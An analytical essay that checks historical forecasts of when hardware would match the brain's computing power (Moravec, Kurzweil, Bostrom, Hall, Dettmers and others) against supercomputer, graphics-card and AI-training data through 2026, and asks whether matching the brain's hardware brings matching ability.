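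The world total is less certain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the count of 15 million H100-equivalents to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a recent year. If that rate applied to the whole stock from January onwards, the total would have been above 30 million by November. Shipments from Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, provide a rough check. They came to about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, twice as much as in the second.

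Epoch AI also sees some evidence that growth in the capacity sold each quarter has slowed since 2024. The evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may have happened because buyers were waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

The following table gives the power and spending behind this growth.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power used by the fastest listed supercomputer | 30 MW | 42 MW |
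| Power capacity of the largest AI site | 300 MW in March | nearly 1,000 MW in November |
| Power needed by the world's AI computing | over 10,000 MW at the end of the year | tens of thousands of MW in July |
| Spending on AI | $60 billion on chips in the last quarter | nearly $1 trillion a year on all capital investment |

The two spending figures aren't directly comparable, because capital investment also includes buildings, cooling and power equipment. Chip spending of $60 billion a quarter is $240 billion a year, so the remaining difference is some mix of those other costs and real growth.

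The largest site's power use roughly tripled in twenty months, which is about a doubling each year, the same rate as between 2019 and 2025. The largest site now needs more than twenty times as much power as LineShine.

SpaceX plans to invest over $74 billion in two American computing campuses, according to Qazinform, while the hardware in the original Colossus cost about $7 billion. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of five of the biggest builders (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

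### OpenAI's trend and Carey's forecast

The computation used in the largest AI training runs grew even faster until several years ago. OpenAI reported in 2018 that it had grown 300,000-fold in about five years, from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017. OpenAI put the doubling time at three and a half months, which is equivalent to more than tenfold growth per year.

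Later that year, Ryan Carey calculated for AI Impacts how long anyone could afford this growth. The computing used in the largest runs was growing tenfold every year, but the price of computing was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million, it would reach $200 billion, roughly 1% of the US economy, in five or six years. He concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, depending on how much people would spend and how quickly prices fell.

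The trend didn't last nearly that long. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. If the old trend had continued, the largest training run by then would have used about 460 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

Carey was right that the trend couldn't continue, but budgets can't have stopped it, since GPT-3 was nowhere near the limits he considered. More likely, the growth up to 2017 was a one-off. AlexNet's developers trained it on two gaming cards, so researchers could increase their computing thousands of times over just by using hardware that large companies already owned. Once they had done that, further growth required new machines.

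The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Colossus could do that much computing in 73 days at 40% of its peak speed. If OpenAI's trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero until July 2025, the largest run would have used about 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, and Colossus would have needed more than 6,000 years.

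## How the dated predictions turned out

Hardware grew more slowly than most forecasters expected, but it still reached many of the estimates of the brain's computing power on time or early. A forecast's success depended mostly on how low its estimate was.

A forecast passes if, by the predicted date, the kind of machine the forecaster named had reached the brain figure at the price the forecaster named. For dates still ahead, the comparison uses hardware from late 2026. Growth is marked separately and passes if the hardware's actual growth factor per decade was at least half the one the forecaster assumed. Unless stated otherwise, speeds are peak 32-bit speeds for home computers and TOP500 scores for supercomputers.

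The oldest forecast is from the mathematician Alan Turing, who expected in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that in about fifty years a computer storing 10⁹ binary digits could do well in the imitation game, his test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Moravec's *After Life* (1989) put the brain at 10¹³ instructions per second, a tenth of the figure in his later work. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997), by Bell and Gray, two computer engineers at Microsoft, used 10¹⁵ operations per second and 10 terabytes of memory for the brain. Bolonkin's *The twenty-first century* (1999) equated the brain with a machine running at 10¹² FLOP/s.

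Later forecasts include one by Kurzweil, printed in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). The AI researcher Schmidhuber (2006) cited estimates that the supercomputers of the time had about 1% of a brain's raw power. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2015 blog post that all such dates were far too early.

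| Forecast | Brain figure (operations per second unless stated) | Machine | Date | Growth assumed per decade | Growth held | Figure reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10⁹ bits | Any computer | About 2000 | None given | – | Yes, by 1985 |
| Moravec, 1989 | 10¹³ | Supercomputer | About 2010 | 32-fold | Yes | Yes, 2002 |
| Moravec, 1989 | 10¹³ | Personal computer | About 2029 | 32-fold | Yes | Yes, 2017 |
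| Bell and Gray, 1997 | 10¹⁵ and 10¹³ bytes | Wearable computer | 2047 | 100-fold | Speed only | Not yet |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁴ bytes | $1,000 machine | 2020s | 1,000-fold | No | Speed only, 2025 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 100- to 1,000-fold | Yes | Yes, 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ | Supercomputer | 2015–2024 | 100- to 1,000-fold | Yes | Yes, 2018 |
| Bolonkin, 1999 | 10¹² | Supercomputer | 2000 | 4- to 10-fold | Yes | Yes, 1996 |
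| Bolonkin, 1999 | 10¹² | Chip with a robot body, $1,000 to $5,000 | 2020–2030 | 4- to 10-fold | Yes | Chip, 2008 |
| Buttazzo, 2001 | 5 × 10¹⁵ bytes | Typical PC | 2029 | 316-fold | No | No |
| Schmidhuber, 2006 | About 3 × 10¹⁶ | Supercomputer equal to 10,000 brains | 2031 | 1,000-fold | No | Only by AI machines |
| Hall, 2007 | 3 × 10¹³ | $1,000 machine | About 2020 | 316-fold | No | Yes, 2020 |
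| Hall, 2007 | 10¹⁶ | Cheap machine | Late 2020s | 316-fold | No | Not yet |
| Kurzweil, 2008 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 machine | About 2020 | 1,000-fold | No | No |
| Markram, 2009 | At least 2 × 10¹⁹ | Brain simulation | 2019 | None given | – | No |
| Dettmers, 2015 | 10²¹ | Supercomputer | 2037–2078 | 10- to 750-fold | Yes | At peak speed, 2026 |

These are well-known forecasts, not a random sample, so the share that succeeded is weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts are in general. "Reached" means only that hardware matched the forecaster's number, which may be a poor estimate of the brain's computing power.

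### Forecasts for supercomputers

Bostrom's forecasts did best. In a postscript of October 2005, he noted that Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, above his lower estimate for the brain. That was about 170 times the record speed he had started from eight years earlier, a doubling every 12.7 months. Summit passed his higher estimate in 2018. Growth from 1997 to 2018 averaged about 250-fold per decade.

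He was also right that Moore's law would become a poor guide after about fifteen years, since growth in the TOP500 record slowed sharply after 2013. Hardware still reached his higher figure within the predicted range because most of the intervening years came before the slowdown and the range was nine years wide.

Companies' plans were sometimes less reliable. In 2000 Bostrom reported that IBM expected its Blue Gene machine to exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second around 2005. The machine IBM delivered reached about a quarter of that speed, and the record didn't pass 10¹⁵ until Roadrunner in 2008.

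Moravec's 1989 forecast was too cautious. He assumed computing would get 1,000 times cheaper every twenty years, or 32-fold per decade. The Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer, had one ten-thousandth of the computing power he estimated for the brain. He expected supercomputers to close that gap in "a little over twenty years", though at his growth rate it would take 27. Japan's Earth Simulator reached his estimate for the brain after 13 years.

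Schmidhuber assumed much faster growth, 1,000-fold per decade, and concluded that computers would be at least a million times faster by 2031. Growth at that rate would make them 30 million times faster over 25 years, while a million-fold increase needs only about 250-fold growth per decade, so his forecast left a lot of room for a slowdown.

The TOP500 record has not kept up even with that. Blue Gene/L led the list when he was writing, at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so his 1% figure implies about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain. LineShine is 7,800 times as fast as Blue Gene/L, or equal to about 80 brains by that estimate. The record would have to grow more than a hundredfold in five years to reach 10,000 brains by 2031.

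The result is different for machines built for AI. Colossus 2 reaches roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second at peak 16-bit speed, about 50,000 times Schmidhuber's estimate for one brain, five years before the date he predicted. But he was extrapolating computing per euro, and most of the growth in AI machines came from larger budgets.

He also expected many computers to have substantially more raw power than a brain by about 2020. Eight machines on the November 2020 list exceeded 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, though it is debatable whether eight counts as many.

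Markram's predicted date would have been wrong even if supercomputers had kept growing 300-fold per decade. His Blue Brain project began in 2005 with a plan to simulate 10,000 neurons in real time on a computer running at 2.28 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. With the 10¹¹ neurons he used elsewhere, the result should be about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The fastest supercomputer of late 2009, Jaguar in Tennessee, ran at 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Growth of 316-fold over the next decade would have produced a machine running at 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 36 times too slow by Bostrom's figure and about 400 times too slow by the corrected one. The actual leader in 2019 was about four times slower than that machine. Markram could have let the simulation run slower than real time, but his team's most detailed published model, from 2015, covered only about 31,000 neurons of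 a rat's cortex. Later simulations have reached 86 billion neurons, but they use far simpler models of each neuron.

### Moravec and Kurzweil against a graphics card

Moravec's 1998 forecast and Kurzweil's both concern a $1,000 machine in or around the 2020s, but their estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 200. A consumer graphics card is the best test, because it offers more computing per dollar than any other part of a home computer. The table gives Nvidia's launch prices and peak speeds. For 2026 it uses two cards launched in January 2025. The 16-bit and 4-bit speeds are for matrix circuits and exclude the advertised speedup from skipping zeros.

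| Card | Launch price | 32-bit speed | 16-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 (2020) | $699 | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 10 GB |
| RTX 5080 (2025) | $999 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 16 GB |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | $1,999 | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 32 GB |

Adjusting for inflation makes the test easier to pass, because Moravec's $1,000 was worth about $1,600 in 2020 and about $2,000 in 2025. In 2020, that bought a modest computer with an RTX 3080, which could perform about a third of his 10¹⁴ operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic and slightly more than 10¹⁴ in 16-bit. By 2025, an RTX 5090 reached 10¹⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic, but the card alone used up the entire budget at its launch price.

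Moravec gets the speed roughly right, then, with three years of the 2020s left. He measured speed in general instructions, and a graphics card is much less flexible than an ordinary processor. Nvidia also counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so counting them as one would halve the speeds. On the other hand, he based his brain figure on programs that process video images, and such programs rarely need 32-bit precision.

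Kurzweil's target was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020. The RTX 3080 fell short by a factor of 670 in 32-bit arithmetic and 42 in 4-bit. Spending the whole inflation-adjusted budget on cards would have roughly halved those gaps. The RTX 5090 is still too slow by a factor of 190 in 32-bit arithmetic and 12 in 4-bit.

The forecast also fails on his other figures. His 2005 book lowered the target to 10¹⁶ and moved the date to around 2023, but even the RTX 5090 reaches only a sixth of that in 4-bit arithmetic. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, predicted that a machine equal to the brain would cost $4,000 in 2019, or about $6,100 after inflation. Eight RTX 3080s cost a little less than that in 2020 but had about an eightieth of the required speed in 32-bit arithmetic.

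According to Scientific American, Kurzweil predicted that the average personal computer will equal 1,000 brains in 2029. That is 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, about 12,000 times the RTX 5090's 4-bit speed, and the average PC is much slower than an RTX 5090.

Some of the numbers in the same article seem to have been out of date. Kurzweil wrote that a $1,000 computer was doubling in speed every year and gaining one MIPS every day. Both can be true only of a computer running at about 500 MIPS, a speed that fits the late 1990s. Hall rated a top-end PC of 2007 at 100,000 MIPS. Growth in the speed of ordinary processors had slowed by 2008, so newer data might have made Kurzweil less confident about the annual doubling.

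He also expected new kinds of hardware to take over as Moore's law ended around 2019. The Independent's *Computers 'to match human brains by 2030'* quotes him predicting that "three-dimensional, molecular computing" would supply the hardware for human-level AI by the 2020s. Molecular computers have not reached the market. Manufacturers do build some flash storage chips in three dimensions, with over 300 layers of cells, but processors still have most of their transistors in a single layer.

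Between the RTX 3080 and the RTX 5080, speed per dollar rose only 1.6-fold after inflation in a little over four years, or about 3-fold per decade. The increase is the same in all three number formats. Launch prices may understate progress, because the RTX 3080 was so scarce that many buyers paid far more. The memory shortage has probably raised prices since the RTX 5080's launch, which would give a 2026 buyer less speed per dollar than the table suggests.

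### Hall's early arrival

Hall's best guess was that a $1,000 machine would run at about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second around 2020. In 2009 he wrote on the Foresight Institute's website that graphics processors had overtaken his forecast. About $500 then bought "a couple of teraflops" (trillion FLOP/s), and he thought a machine of the size he had in mind was now within a hobbyist's reach.

A dedicated hobbyist could have afforded the full figure, but not for $1,000. At $500 for two trillion FLOP/s, it cost about $8,000. The RTX 3080 almost reached it in 2020 for $699, so Hall's original date was very accurate and his correction was premature.

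His growth rate was still wrong. He started in 2007 from a PC running at 10¹¹ operations per second. Based on his 2009 prices, switching to graphics processors raised the speed that $1,000 could buy about 40-fold in two years. Over the next eleven years, it rose only about tenfold. Growth over the whole period averaged around 100-fold per decade, and his predicted date turned out right because he had added a few years to the date his formula gave.

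That switch can't be repeated, which makes his more conservative forecast of 10¹⁶ operations per second in the late 2020s harder to meet. An RTX 5090 would need to be 95 times faster to reach it in 32-bit arithmetic and six times faster in 4-bit.

Bolonkin, whose target was easier, believed that computers would match the human brain's capabilities by the end of the twentieth century. By his own figure, they had already done so before he published, when Intel built a supercomputer running at a trillion FLOP/s in December 1996. He also forecast that a human-equivalent chip, together with a robot body, would cost $1,000 to $5,000 between 2020 and 2030. AMD sold a graphics card with the required speed for $199 in 2008.

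Bolonkin's stated growth rate doesn't lead to his date. He wrote that computer speed doubles every three to five years, and that the supercomputers he described cost $55 million or more. At that pace, the price of a trillion FLOP/s would fall to $5,000 between 2036 and 2063. Only the price in his forecast for the body has come true. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree introduced a small humanoid robot starting at $5,900, or about $3,000 in 1999 money, but Bolonkin meant a body that could house an immortal electronic person.

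### Forecasts that included memory

Turing thought that 10⁹ bits of memory (125 megabytes) would be enough for the imitation game, at least against a blind opponent. He noted that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held twice that. The estimates he had seen of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he favoured the low end. The average PC had close to 125 megabytes of memory in 2001, and the Cray-2 supercomputer already had over ten times as much in 1985.

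Turing thought that existing computers were probably fast enough, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. But a brain has tens of billions of nerve cells working at once, while the computers of 1950 did one thing at a time. His estimate of the speed required was therefore at least 10 billion times lower than modern estimates, a far larger error than any in his storage forecast.

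Moravec needed a machine with 10¹⁴ bytes of memory as well as 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He attributed the usual balance of one byte per instruction per second to buyers, who spend their next dollar on memory if their machine is fast but can run only small programs, and on speed if it has plenty of memory but is slow.

That balance no longer holds, since an RTX 5080 has one byte of memory for every 3,500 operations per second. Moravec's 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100,000 gigabytes, would fill 6,250 of these cards. As ordinary PC memory, it would cost up to $2.7 million at October 2026 shop prices. His forecast of $1,000 for a complete machine was therefore too low by a factor of more than a thousand on memory alone, although the same amount of disk storage would cost only a few thousand dollars.

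Bell and Gray made the same kind of error. They expected processing, storage and networks to keep growing 100-fold per decade, and relied on an industry roadmap for the years to 2010. Its forecast for 2010 was a computer with 30 gigabytes of memory that ran 15 billion instructions per second. The average notebook that year had about 3 gigabytes, while top-end PCs had passed the predicted speed by 2007. The roadmap's forecast for memory chips was 8 gigabytes by 2010, but the largest standard chips reached only half of that around 2023.

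Their forecast for the brain is due in 2047. An RTX 5090 already exceeds 10¹⁵ operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, but it draws up to 575 watts, too much for a wearable computer. If memory per PC keeps growing 8-fold per decade, a typical PC will reach their 10 terabytes around 2055. If disk storage counts, a home computer can have that much today.

An earlier forecast by Bell was more accurate. In 1975 he predicted that a $1 million computer system with 8 megabytes of memory would sell for $8,000 in 1997, and by his own account it did. That was only a 9-fold fall in price per decade. He and Gray remarked that his hardware forecasts had usually been conservative and his software forecasts optimistic. Their 1997 memory forecast, however, was not conservative.

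Buttazzo based his forecast on computer memory alone, and it did the worst. The date he predicted is three years away, but a typical PC has less than a hundred-thousandth of the memory he expected by then.

### Dettmers and the case for a much later date

Dettmers modelled each neuron as a small neural network and so estimated that the brain performs at least 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He thought the TOP500 benchmark overstated computers' performance, so he used HPCG, which tests memory more heavily. The best HPCG score was then 5.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 21 doublings below his estimate for the brain.

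He gave three dates, each based on a different rate of growth. Doubling every three years, roughly the pace of improvement in network connections, leads to 2078. Doubling every 1.8 years, the average pace of the previous sixty years, leads to 2053. His earliest date, 2037, is supposed to follow from Moore's law, but it requires computing to double about once a year. Doubling every two years would have given him 2057. He thought a date after 2080 was more realistic because he expected physical limits and rising costs to slow growth.

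He may well be right on his chosen benchmark. The HPCG record has grown 38-fold since 2015, doubling every 2.1 years. At that rate, it would reach his figure for the brain around 2059. But growth has been much slower since 2020, and at that slower rate the record would not reach his figure until after 2200.

HPCG turned out to be a poor guide to AI training speed. Dettmers expected it to overstate how fast large machines could train neural networks, because the processors must constantly exchange updates over the network. But engineers found ways to divide up the work and built much faster connections. Meta reported in 2024 that it had used 38 to 43% of its chips' peak speed while training Llama 3, a language model, on up to 16,000 H100s. By comparison, LineShine reaches about 1% of its TOP500 speed on HPCG.

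Colossus 2 already exceeds his brain figure at peak 16-bit speed, eleven years before his earliest date. At 40% of peak, it reaches just over half that figure, assuming the whole site could work on one job, which nobody has shown. Meta's Hyperion would pass the figure even at 40% of peak if it reaches its planned size in January 2028.

He also underestimated how much people would spend. He doubted that anyone could justify a dedicated power plant for a supercomputer, but Colossus 2 needs about forty times as much power as Tianhe-2 did. His doubts about memory and chip manufacturing were mostly sound, but AI companies got around the slowdown by buying more chips.

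### Studies of forecasters' accuracy

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a larger set of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, beginning with Turing's. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This suggests that many people choose a date near enough to be interesting but far enough away that they won't soon be proved wrong.

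Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this comparison to a spreadsheet error, since the data didn't record who was an expert, and they agreed with her. The clustering doesn't depend on that comparison.

Forecasts of hardware can cluster too. Kurzweil in 1999, Schmidhuber in 2006 and Hall in 2007 all predicted dates 20 to 25 years ahead. Their arithmetic provides another explanation, since they used high estimates of the brain's computing power and fast growth rates for hardware. But forecasters choose those inputs, and Hall's list of brain estimates would have supported any date from 2007 to 2031.

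Armstrong also organised two audits of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, using volunteers from the online forum LessWrong and elsewhere. They assessed 172 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and found about half right and half wrong. Armstrong split the predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers assessed them. They judged more than half plainly false.

Kurzweil rated his predictions much more favorably. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of those he had made for 2009 and counted 127, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. Part of the difference comes from vague wording, which lets a sympathetic reader count a device as common when only a few people own one. The volunteers weren't a representative panel, but their reputations didn't depend on the result.

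Both audits cover far more than hardware, including education, medicine and the arts. They count every statement equally, so they can't show whether his growth curve was more accurate than his other predictions. The curve fails the test against graphics cards, which is a more useful way to judge it.

### Where the errors came from

The forecasts for cheap machines are the easiest to compare because they concern nearly the same hardware and differ mainly in the figure they use for the brain. The next table shows when a graphics card costing no more than $2,000 reached each figure in 32-bit arithmetic. The last two dates are projections from the RTX 5090 that assume growth of 27-fold per decade, the long-run rate for the best-value cards.

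| Brain figure | Card reached it | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2017 | About 2029 (Moravec, 1989) |
| 3 × 10¹³ | 2020 | About 2020 (Hall) |
| 10¹⁴ | 2025 | 2020s (Moravec, 1998) |
| 10¹⁶ | About 2039 | Late 2020s (Hall), 2023 (Kurzweil, 2005) |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2041 | About 2020 (Kurzweil, 2008) |

As the estimate of the brain's computing power rises, the forecasts go from twelve years too late to about twenty years too early. Low estimates were safer because hardware could reach them before slower growth had much effect. If Kurzweil had used Moravec's 10¹⁴ with his own annual doubling, his date would have been 2012, about 13 years too early. His estimate was higher, so hardware needed more years of slow growth to reach it, and his date was 21 years too early.

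Moravec's two forecasts cover almost the same amount of growth. In 1989 a typical desktop computer was a million times slower than his estimate for the brain. By 1997 personal computers were about ten times faster, but he had raised the estimate tenfold, so the gap was still a millionfold. The estimate rose because he scaled up from the retina by volume alone in 1998, whereas in 1989 he had used a compromise between the ratio of neurons and the ratio of volumes.

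In both cases, hardware took 28 years to close the gap, growing about 140-fold per decade. In 1989 he had expected 32-fold, which was too pessimistic. In 1998 he believed that speed was doubling every year and might soon double faster. Yearly doubling would have produced the machine in 2017, but he cautiously gave the whole of the 2020s as his date, which offset most of the error in his growth rate.

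The 140-fold rate is generous because it starts with ordinary processors and ends with graphics cards, so it includes the gain from moving to a more specialised chip. Hall's forecast also includes that gain. Without the move to graphics cards, Moravec's 1998 prediction would probably have failed. A good 16-core desktop processor of 2024 peaks at about 5 × 10¹² operations per second, a twentieth of his figure.

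Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s falls between the forecasters' figures. The RTX 5090 already exceeds that speed in 4-bit arithmetic. If speed grows 27-fold per decade, a $2,000 card would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s around 2028 in 16-bit and around 2032 in 32-bit. At the latest cards' rate of 3-fold per decade, it would do so in about 2033 in 16-bit and about 2045 in 32-bit.

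## Whether matching hardware brings matching ability

People care about when hardware will match the brain mainly because they expect machines to match human abilities at about the same time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls this inference "assumed rather than demonstrated". Hall made the inference openly in a 2006 essay on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* Using the same kind of projection as in his book, he concluded that AI built on clever algorithms, which would need less computing, would become viable in the 2010s, and brute-force AI in the 2020s.

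Buttazzo treated hardware as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and his claim was not about ability. In 2008 he wrote that a machine might not be self-aware even if nobody could tell it from a person in conversation, and that nobody can measure self-awareness from outside. What AI systems can do therefore doesn't test his claim. Moravec and Minsky made claims about ability, and they disagreed about how much it would improve with faster hardware.

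### Moravec's case for hardware

Moravec argued that AI improves at the rate researchers get faster machines. His best evidence came from computer vision. Programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS, but they needed about 10,000 MIPS to find objects in clutter. Faster machines also changed the methods. Text-reading programs of the late 1980s ran at about 10 MIPS and relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, while programs above 100 MIPS could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

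He used the same idea to explain why AI had disappointed people during the thirty years when its programs ran on about 1 MIPS of computing power. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that these examples came from fields many AI researchers had avoided because they thought speed was the limit there. They had instead chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and a faster machine wouldn't obviously help with those. Moravec answered that human intuition needs both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. He conceded that other obstacles would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous machines, but maintained that computing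 power was "the pacing factor for AI" at the time.

He then tried the idea in a simple model. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS machine, AI needs 10⁸ MIPS, and computing halves in price every year. They get there in year 20. If their funder dismisses all but ten and spends the savings on computers, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time. So even in his model, the date depends on how many people are looking for the right program.

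Minsky thought a good PC of 2007, rated at 10¹¹ operations per second on Hall's scale, was already fast enough. Hall argued on the Foresight Institute's website that slow machines had done lasting damage by pushing researchers towards algorithms that ran quickly on them. As a result, he wrote, researchers put a great deal of effort into optimising programs before anyone had a general one that worked.

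Minsky's view looks better now than it did then, at least for running a program. A language model with a billion parameters (the numbers it learns) needs about two operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. A PC at 10¹¹ operations per second could therefore produce up to 50 tokens a second, or fewer because of limited memory bandwidth. Models of that size can hold a simple conversation, though they are far from human ability. But training one on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations, which would take the same PC 19,000 years.

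### Running a mind and training one

The early forecasts estimate the computing speed needed to run a finished mind. Modern AI systems also have to learn, and Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. A forecast that ignores training therefore omits much of what is needed to produce the software.

Moravec expected large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the machine in a robot, to do the learning, and manufacturers to copy the results into every robot. His date for matching the brain, however, is for the cheap machine in the robot. A factory computer 1,000 times as fast as his estimate for the brain would run at 10¹⁷ operations per second and would have needed about six years to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

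One way to put training and the brain on the same scale is to count how many operations a brain performs while growing up. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used eighteen years of brain activity as a milestone for training runs. With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the sum is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 18 years × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds per year ≈ 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but the hardware allows an estimate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that training took about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips 90 to 100 days. At a third of their peak speed, the chips would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is consistent with Epoch AI's list of large models, which gives 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus and describes that model as similar to GPT-4.

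| Training run | FLOP | Childhoods, if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ | Childhoods, if the brain runs at 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 1.6 × 10²³ | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 35 | 0.35 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 880 | 9 |

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, developers passed the childhood milestone, the computation a brain performs in eighteen years, between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month, or about 700 childhoods of computation. No system trained past this milestone had the full range of abilities of an eighteen-year-old.

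Carey had said that the milestone would matter only if the machine learned as efficiently as a person, from similar data, and started with similar built-in knowledge. These conditions were not met. By Moravec's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, AlphaGo Zero had already used about three childhoods' worth of computation, yet it could only play Go. It needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which at an hour a game is nearly 300 years of nonstop play.

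Language models need even more training. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times the number of words a child hears by the early teens. The gap in energy use is similar. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours and cost about $490 million. A 20-watt brain uses about 3,150 kilowatt-hours in eighteen years, about 100,000 times less.

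This comparison slightly understates the machines, because a trained model stores far more facts than any teenager knows and its owner can copy it at almost no cost. A child also starts with whatever evolution has built into the brain. Carey included an estimate that simulating the evolution of nervous systems would take more than 10⁴¹ FLOP. The computation needed to train a human-like mind could lie anywhere between these two milestones, or below both if someone finds a better learning method.

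### What AI could do when chips reached the brain figures

If matching the brain's computing power brought matching ability, AI should have changed noticeably when ordinary hardware reached that level. Nobody knows which estimate of the brain's computing power is correct, so the next table takes four and gives the year a single Nvidia accelerator reached each one. Accelerator speeds are peak 16-bit figures except in the last row.

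| Year | Chip | Speed, operations per second | Brain figure reached | AI at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | P100 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 10¹³ (Moravec, 1980s) | AlphaGo beat a top Go professional |
| 2017 | V100 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1998) | AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go |
| 2022 | H100 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith), within 1% | ChatGPT wrote essays and short programs |
| 2025 | GB300 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ in 4-bit | 10¹⁶ (Hall) | GPT-5 did programming tasks that take people hours |

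By Moravec's figure, hardware matched the brain while AI was still weak at most things people do. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), Google's language model BERT-Large scored 80.5 in October 2018 on GLUE, a set of short exercises in understanding English. People score about 87, but they can also hold a conversation, which BERT couldn't do.

In 2015 Grace wrote that if Moravec's figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". She argued that if hardware passed parity with the brain uneventfully, that would rule out the idea that hardware is overwhelmingly important. Hardware has already done so if the brain's figure is 10¹⁴ or lower, but it has yet to reach parity if the figure is much higher. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gave a 30% chance that hardware matching the brain at a similar cost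 had already arrived, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later.

The arrival of the H100 and ChatGPT in the same year, 2022, is weak evidence that the forecast came true, even for someone who prefers the 10¹⁵ estimate. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on thousands of A100s at once, each with only a third of the H100's speed, so the speed of a single chip had little to do with GPT-4's ability.

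Ability has also kept rising without any matching jump in hardware. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single capability score and compared it with a measure from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long people need for the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. The relation they found is

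task length in minutes ≈ e^(3.69 × score − 4.58).

GPT-4's score of 1.60 corresponds to about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's score of 2.65 to about 3 hours. That is nearly a fiftyfold increase between 2023 and 2025, and a data center full of H100s could have run either model.

Ho and colleagues also found that the pace of progress roughly doubled around April 2024, a few months before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. No estimate of the brain's computing power predicts a change at that date. The finding is tentative because their method also showed an acceleration in 38% of trials on artificial data that contained none.

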